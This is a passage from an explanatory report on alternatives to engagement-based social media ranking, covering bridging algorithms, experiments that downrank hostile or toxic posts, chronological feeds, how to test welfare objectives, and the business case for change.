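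The simplest way to choose notes is by their share of helpful ratings. Birdwatch started this way, requiring 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, but researchers found that rule vulnerable to coordinated abuse. A side with enough raters can get any note that favours it approved.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating like this:

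predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The average measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and leniency measures how far one rater departs from that average. The last term is large when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system therefore attributes partisan approval to viewpoint and scores the note only on the approval that remains, which it treats as general helpfulness.

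For example, suppose raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1, and set the average and leniency to zero. Everyone on the first side rates note Y as helpful (1) and everyone on the second rates it as unhelpful (0), while note X gets 0.7 from both sides. For note Y,

general helpfulness + note's viewpoint = 1

general helpfulness − note's viewpoint = 0

Adding the two lines gives a general helpfulness of 0.5.

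| | First side's rating | Second side's rating | Average if four raters in five are on the first side | Note's viewpoint | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Note Y | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Note Y has the higher average, but note X has the higher general helpfulness. Y's general helpfulness would still be 0.5 if 99 in 100 raters were on the first side, so in this example recruiting more supporters wouldn't raise it.

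The system works out people's viewpoints from their ratings alone, by finding the numbers that best reproduce those ratings. It used about 160,000 ratings from the first 45 weeks. In surveys, people with different politics found the notes it chose more helpful than those chosen by a rule without bridging. On Twitter, people who saw a note under a post were significantly less likely to share it. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter, but they tested the notes on representative samples of its users as well as on the volunteers who rate them.

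A feed could use the same idea by treating likes as ratings and adding each post's general appeal to its score. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment that tried something similar. Five hundred Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 others, half liberal and half conservative, stated their beliefs on the topics, read three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Posts approved by the reader's own side left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated those feeds as more insightful. Posts approved by both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. A separate ranking, which chose posts likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate, did improve accuracy. Feed designers may therefore have to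 decide whether agreement or accuracy matters more. Participants read only three posts in an artificial feed, so the results may not hold for people who use a real one for months.

### Objectives built from social-science scales

Bridging by votes needs votes, and a new post has none. A language model can score a post's text as soon as it appears, if someone decides what to look for. Chenyan Jia and colleagues borrowed the answer from social science, where researchers already had scales for measuring attitudes that threaten democracy. The version that Piccardi and colleagues use has eight:

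- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgements of politicised facts

The language model checks a political post for each of these and counts how many it finds. A post with four or more counts as hostile, and the system moves it down the feed. A post that attacks the other party's tax plan might score 0. One that calls the party's voters traitors, says nobody should befriend or work with them, and welcomes violence against them would score at least 4. The model's labels matched those of trained human raters about as well as the raters matched each other.

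This method makes the value judgement unusually easy to inspect. Outsiders can read the eight items, argue about whether distrust of other people belongs on the list, and ask why the threshold is four rather than three. They could not do this with a model trained on thousands of examples to predict "bad for democracy".

### Ten days with fewer hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested this objective on X in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. *Science* published the study the following year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. X was not involved in the experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feed before they saw it.

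The 1,256 people who finished were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, when hostile posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Moving the posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group, and adding more raised it by 23%.

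Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

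The two treatments had opposite effects, which makes the result more convincing, but the sizes of those effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true figure could be almost zero or nearly double the estimate. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 4 points) while scrolling, but this difference did not appear in the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

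### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to find out which changes to a feed work best. They held a competition for new rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025 they tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit, again with a browser extension. Each of the 9,386 Americans in the sample got one new ranking or kept the platforms' own.

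The table shows effects in standard deviations. "Polarisation" combines how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other and how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. "Experience" combines answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful on a platform or seen something bad for the world. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

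| Ranking | What it does | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
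| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Polarisation fell slightly. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, though taken alone that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trust in other people rose a little. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. They also had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news, even when the ranking added news.

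People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse overall, mainly because of two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that reading more about the other side may be "just kind of a downer". Both rankings also added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow.

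The second ranking in the table is the most attractive of the five for a designer, since it reduced polarisation without making people's experience detectably worse. Its score for a post is roughly

average of good qualities − ½ × average of divisive rhetoric − ½ × average of toxicity

Suppose two posts both average 0.6 for good qualities. The first is calm, with 0.2 for divisive rhetoric and 0.1 for toxicity, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.45. The second tells a moving personal story and then insults half the country. It has 0.6 for both divisive rhetoric and toxicity, so it scores 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The first ranking in the table counts only good qualities, so it would score these posts equally. This might explain why it had less effect, although the experiment was too small to show that any one ranking was better than another.

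Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to Community Notes, had one of the smallest effects. It relied on a language model's predictions of how the average Republican and the average Democrat would rate each post, rather than on actual votes, and nobody systematically checked those predictions. Its small effect therefore doesn't refute bridging by votes.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Stray and colleagues call these effects small, but the increase on X was about a tenth, because participants averaged only about three minutes a day there in the browser where the extension ran. Nobody knows why the effects differed between platforms. A company can't assume that its current ranking already maximises engagement, or that adding a social goal must reduce the time users spend on its platform.

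### Whether this is social engineering

The people in these experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. Ordinary users would not have agreed, and they might never find out, since three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment noticed no effect on their experience. A critic could fairly say that a company that quietly changes how millions of voters feel about a political party is practising social engineering, even if it makes those feelings warmer.

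Defenders of social goals usually reply that feeds already influence political attitudes. The X experiment supports them, because adding hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, and ranking by engagement affects how many such posts people see. But, as with paternalism, the fact that feeds already have this influence doesn't make every aim acceptable. For example, the same browser extension could have made people warmer towards whichever party was in government.

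Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict less destructive, not to end it or enforce consensus. Their measures treat both parties alike, which rules out the most obvious abuse. But people in the experiment seemed to become warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own by similar amounts, though either change alone could have been due to chance. It isn't obvious that the second change is an improvement, and a party that depends on its members' loyalty might not consider it one.

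Correcting people's misperceptions of each other is a more modest aim and easier to defend. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2,000 American partisans used one of three feeds on Bluesky for eight weeks in 2024. The feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users left people with a more accurate idea of how others think political discussion should go. If a few furious accounts fill a feed, readers may conclude that everyone on the other side is furious. A platform that corrects this impression gives people a more accurate picture and leaves them to decide how they feel.

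Letting people choose would remove much of the complaint. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But people who enjoy hostile posts are unlikely to turn them down, so a social goal still needs a default, which a citizen panel could set. The company should also announce the default. Moving insults down a feed reduces how many insults people see whether or not they know about the change, so a platform would have no good reason to keep it secret.

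### Dissent that only one side approves of

Bridging may also favour posts that offend nobody. Suppose a furious post exposes a mayor's corruption, and all the mayor's critics approve of it while all the mayor's supporters disapprove. Meanwhile, 70% of each side like a post about a new park. The park post would score 0.7 and the corruption post 0.5, as in the earlier example of the two notes.

The comparison with majority voting is more favourable to bridging, because a minority does better under bridging. If only one person in five opposes the mayor, the post has an average rating of 0.2, and bridging raises it to 0.5. However, this depends on the version of bridging. Diverse Approval gave each post the lower of its two predicted ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and excluded anything below 3. A post with a predicted rating of 5 from critics and 1 from supporters would have been excluded,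 and because this ranking replaced political posts, it would probably also have removed the post from feeds where it already appeared.

Neither version distinguishes justified dissent from slander. If the accusation against the mayor were false, the post would get the same approvals and disapprovals, and so the same score. Bridging could also fail a small minority whose members are spread across both political sides. Almost all the ratings come from people outside the minority, so a joke mocking it could get 0.7 from both left and right and look like common ground.

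These faults matter less in Community Notes than they would in a feed. If a note fails to win over both sides, the post it was written about stays up and people can go on arguing, whereas a feed that applied the same test to posts would show the ones that failed to few people.

Scoring posts on how they are written protects dissent better than scoring them on who approves of them. In the ranking that moved toxic posts down, the highest score for moral outrage lowered a post's total by 1/18 of a point, while the highest score for reasoning raised it by 1/6. An angry post with good evidence would therefore gain overall, as long as it avoided insults and threats. This still disadvantages people who have been wronged and can't write about it calmly. A designer can limit the damage by giving the social goal a modest weight, so that a post many people badly want to see can still reach them.

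### Whether such small effects last

A change of 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the average gap between how Americans feel about their own party and the other. Stray and colleagues equate it to two and a half years of rising polarisation, but that is mostly because polarisation rises slowly. They also acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people less committed to democracy. The experiment gives some support to those who doubt this link, since it reduced dislike but not support for violence.

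Effects this small would matter little if they also wore off. One-off treatments, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effects fade. A ranking can stay in place indefinitely, so its effect could last unless people get used to it. The X experiment doesn't show whether they would, because it measured feelings the day after a week of treatment.

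The Challenge ran long enough to measure a lasting effect, and Stray and colleagues think it probably did. But their main estimate combines a survey from just before the November election with one from January, and more people answered the first. At the time of the November survey, three of the five rankings had been running on Facebook for only a week or two. The combined figure therefore doesn't show whether the effect grew or shrank over the winter.

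Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. Their extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people use social media most. People who feel less hostile also share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would see fewer too. Politicians and journalists might change their tone if outrage stopped bringing them readers. All of this is plausible, but they might also learn to open their attacks with personal stories, because the formula rewards those.

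Only a platform could find out. Several of the researchers are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will let people on Bluesky choose or create feeds of this kind. It should show whether anyone wants these feeds, but it will show much less about how authors would respond, unless enough people choose the feeds to give authors a reason to write for them.

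## Testing a new objective and counting its cost

A platform can run an experiment to find out whether a new objective would be better for people. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) records what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on about such experiments. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 a year and sometimes more than 100,000. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and companies use it to estimate long-term business results. To learn about users' welfare, they would still need random assignment but would have to change much else about the experiments.

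### Designing the test

Suppose a video app ranks clips by predicted viewing time, and its designers want to rank them by how likely people are to be glad the next morning that they watched. A fair test would go roughly like this:

1. Before the test, the company writes down how it will measure welfare and what result would make it adopt the new objective.
2. It assigns users to the two objectives at random and changes nothing else.
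3. It keeps some users on the old objective for at least a year.
4. It surveys people in both groups, including those who have stopped using the app.
5. It compares the worst-off users in each group as well as the averages.
6. It publishes the results, whatever they are.

The company has to commit in advance to the measures it will judge by, because it has so many to choose from. If the new objective has no effect and the company tests 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. The company also shouldn't judge the new feed only by the survey answers that the feed tries to predict, since Goodhart's law applies to those too. It could also ask users about their sleep, mood or regret over the past month.

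Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms start a new holdout group every year and freeze its version of the product for at least 12 months, with exceptions only for changes that prevent direct harm. They want an outside auditor to check the old version, because a company that stopped retraining that version's models would make the new one look better than it is. But a frozen holdout group misses all the year's changes, so it can show that users are worse off than they would have been under last year's product, but not that the new objective is to blame. To test the objective, the company needs a group that gets every other change but keeps the old objective.

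Surveys inside the app miss everyone who has left. Suppose 90% of users rate their lives 7 out of 10 and the other 10% rate theirs 2, for an average of 6.5. If the new feed drives away the unhappy 10%, the average among those who remain rises to 7, although nobody is happier. The company therefore has to contact people outside the app and count everyone it originally assigned to the test. Outside researchers find this much harder. Stray and colleagues report that of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, only 5,294 still had it the following January.

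### How many people to ask

Since ranking changes usually shift well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a serious test should be able to detect an effect of about that size. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in standard deviations)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an objective with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. For an effect of 0.05, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025 = 6,272, or about 6,300 people per group. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people.

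These are people who answer the survey. If only 2% of those asked do, the company has to ask about 315,000 people per group, which is easy for Facebook but impossible for most start-ups. Asking the same people the same question before the test reduces the number needed, by about half if their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7.

A test that is too small will tend to favour the objective that raises engagement. With 1,000 answers per group, the company has only a 20% chance of detecting a loss of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, but it may easily detect a rise in viewing time from its logs. Managers would then read that the new feed raised viewing and had "no significant effect" on well-being. To avoid this, the company can decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate, and launch only if the results make a larger loss unlikely.

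Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. If an average loss of 0.05 standard deviations is a loss of 0.5 for one user in ten, a company that knew which users to look at could detect it with only 63 of them in each group. The company has to name these users in advance, for instance as teenagers who often watch dieting videos, because searching dozens of subgroups will turn up an apparent effect by chance. It can also compare how many people in each group report serious distress, without having to guess who they are.

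### Why short tests favour engagement

A more gripping feed lengthens sessions on the first day, but people take much longer to decide whether an app is worth using. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media platform changes its ranking, half of the eventual effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to appear. If the effect follows an exponential curve with that half-life, a test captures about 15% of it after one week and 28% after two.

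Suppose the new objective makes each visit 0.5% shorter from the start, but eventually leads people to visit 1% more often.

| Time since the change | Length of visits | Number of visits | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −0.5% | +0.15% | −0.35% |
| 2 weeks | −0.5% | +0.28% | −0.22% |
| 1 month | −0.5% | +0.5% | 0 |
| 3 months | −0.5% | +0.88% | +0.38% |
| 1 year | −0.5% | +1% | +0.5% |

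A team that decides after two weeks will drop the change, even though it would have increased the total time people spend on the app. Short tests can also overstate the benefit of features that grab attention. When Pinterest tried badges, the small alerts on an app's icon, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

However, most experts at the workshop did not think that effects often change direction. Netflix's researchers looked at 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. This is good evidence that short tests usually work for companies' purposes. But the exceptions include changes to signals of content quality and relevance, which are close to what a welfare objective would change. Companies also tend to stop tests that begin badly, so they rarely learn whether the results would have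 become good over a year.

The Netflix comparison also uses the company's own measures. A feed that keeps Maya up until one in the morning may raise her viewing both in the first week and a year later, but neither figure would measure her tiredness.

### What random assignment of individuals misses

Even a year-long test can't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed, as long as most people still have the old one. A teenager with a calmer feed still gets messages at midnight from friends who are awake using the old feed. If many users feel trapped on a platform because everyone else is there, changing the feed for one of them won't free that person. Creators won't change either if only 1% of users have the new ranking, because giving up clickbait would lose them views among the other 99%.

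A company can capture some of these effects by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, but people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra answer adds less information. The number of people needed goes up by a factor of

1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × similarity within towns

With 1,000 people per town and a similarity of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the company needs about 69,000 people per group, in 69 towns. Comparing towns could show whether friends influence one another, but most creators have audiences far beyond one town. To see how creators respond, the company would have to switch a whole country or language to the new objective. It would then have so few countries or languages to compare that luck or local events could explain the result.

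### Chronological feeds

Many legislators who want to curb ranking by engagement have turned to chronological feeds, which researchers have tested several times. In the best-known trial, researchers recruited 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election and gave some of them a chronological feed from October to December, as Princeton University (2023) describes. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%, as Cunningham and colleagues report. People also saw more political content, though less uncivil content on Facebook, according to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

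Untrustworthy posts increased because the chronological feed removed both parts of the platforms' ordinary ranking, predicted engagement and signals of quality. Since the trial removed both at once, it doesn't show what would happen if a platform kept the quality signals and relied less on engagement.

A short test can also understate how much a change reduces use of a platform, as trials of chronological feeds show. When Facebook tried one in 2018, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

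The later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives a reason to doubt what the 2020 trial seemed to suggest, that feed algorithms have little influence on people's politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

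| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, in standard deviations | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, in standard deviations | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Hostility between parties and party loyalty | No significant change | No significant change |

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and after seven weeks their *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so the 2020 trial, which only switched it off, could easily have missed this effect. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to the algorithm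 from those who don't. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality.

A company that tests a welfare objective only on existing users could make the same mistake, because those users still have the habits and followed accounts they acquired under the old objective. It should also test the new one on people who have just joined.

The X experiment found no significant effect on well-being either, but it was too small to show whether there was one. Well-being was an estimated 0.033 standard deviations lower for people who switched the algorithm on. Judging by the reported p-value, the true effect could plausibly range from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.10.

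### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of hiding toxic content from social media users. The study included 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid from a randomly chosen group any text on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube that at least three in ten raters would probably have called toxic. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies on their screens.

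Time on Facebook fell by 9%, and people saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Their own posts and comments were also less toxic. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but profanity alone made no difference. Toxic posts therefore seem to attract attention partly from people who would rather not have seen them.

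Trading some engagement for welfare is not always straightforward. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, which asked about anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic posts made people's symptoms worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suspect that the filter cut people off from what their friends were talking about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers.

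The sample was too small to conclude that insults are good for people, and the standard error implies that the true effect on symptoms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had many more participants, a ranking that moved toxic posts down without hiding them had no detectable effect on well-being. Still, a company that measured its success by how much toxicity its users saw would have counted the filter as a success, and could have found the problem only by asking users about their mental health.

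The benefit to other people is uncertain too. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering did not lead people to join in more, write fewer offensive posts or visit more often. This is evidence against the hope that civility spreads between users, but it also suggests that a platform can filter offensive content without losing visits.

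Companies also need to check why a harmful behaviour became rarer. In the feed experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), people shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind, and less because they became less likely to share the toxic ones. A company that reported only the total number of toxic shares would overstate how much its new ranking had changed people's willingness to share toxic posts.

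### Fewer notifications

Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test that sent some people only the notifications most relevant to them. These people spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the group that had kept the old system. Perhaps they became more willing to open notifications once the pointless ones stopped.

Instagram found another way to send fewer notifications, using a model that estimates how much difference a notification makes instead of how likely someone is to click on it (Meta, 2022). Suppose one user has a 90% chance of opening the app with a notification and an 88% chance without, while another has a 30% chance with and a 10% chance without. A system based on likely clicks would notify the first user, who would probably have opened the app anyway, while the newer model would notify the second. Instagram sent substantially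 fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

Both tests show that a company can stop annoying people while losing little or nothing. But neither test measured welfare, and the second user in the example may be trying to use Instagram less.

### Whether one company can afford to change

Some changes that are good for users will cost a company money, and its managers may then say that rivals would take advantage. The argument runs as follows:

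1. A feed that serves users' welfare will hold their attention for less time than one that maximises engagement.
2. Users will spend some of the time they save on rival apps that still maximise engagement.
3. The company will therefore lose income and eventually users, while people will spend almost as much time on gripping feeds as before.
4. So a company that changes its objective alone harms itself and achieves very little.

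The first premise is often true but not always, as the notification tests show. The second has good support. In the first experiment on toxic posts, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social media, where the extension hid nothing, which is more than the 1.3 minutes a day that Facebook lost. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that a platform may not capture all the benefits of reducing toxicity.

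This discourages companies from going first. Suppose two similar platforms each earn $100 million a year, and one loses $9 million by switching to a welfare objective. Its rival gains $5 million of that, and the other $4 million disappears because people use their phones less.

| | The rival keeps its objective | The rival also switches |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its objective | $100 million | $105 million |
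| The company switches | $91 million | $96 million |

The company earns $9 million more by keeping its objective than by switching, whether or not its rival switches. If both switch, each earns only $4 million less than before. So if the company switches alone, more than half of its $9 million loss comes from the rival not switching too.

The usual reply is that people who are happier with an app keep using it for longer. Suppose 5% of users quit each month, so the average user stays for 20 months. If the new objective cuts daily use by 9%, the company breaks even on each user once the monthly quitting rate falls to 4.55%, because the average user then stays for 22 months. This could well happen, but the company would lose income for well over a year before it recovered the money, and investors may not wait. The argument also holds only where users' welfare and the company's long-term interests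 coincide, so the company would still have no reason to stop showing Maya clips that she will keep coming back for.

Subscriptions would remove part of the conflict, since a company that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra when someone watches for a third hour. The fee needed to replace lost advertising can be small. In the experiment on toxic posts, Facebook and Twitter lost an estimated $440 in advertising over six weeks, or about 60 cents per participant, which a fee of about 43 cents a month would have covered. This estimate counts only use in a desktop browser, and the same loss per person across 200 million users would come to about $1 billion a year. But subscription services want engagement too, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes even the 4% of engagement that Netflix would lose by using its old ranking method as economically large.

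Rules that bind every competitor are the most direct answer to the objection, because they move the two companies in the example from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Each company still loses the $4 million that nobody else gains, and people may still turn to games or other products that the rules don't cover. A badly chosen rule would also spread a mistake to every platform. If the experiment on mental health is right, a law requiring all platforms to hide toxic posts would have been such a mistake, and users would have had no other feed to turn to.

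The easiest rule to defend may therefore be one about testing. Moehring and colleagues, writing with American law in mind, want the law to require platforms to run year-long holdouts, publish the results and let an independent auditor check them. Legislators wouldn't have to agree on what a feed should maximise, and no company would be the only one publishing bad news about its own product.
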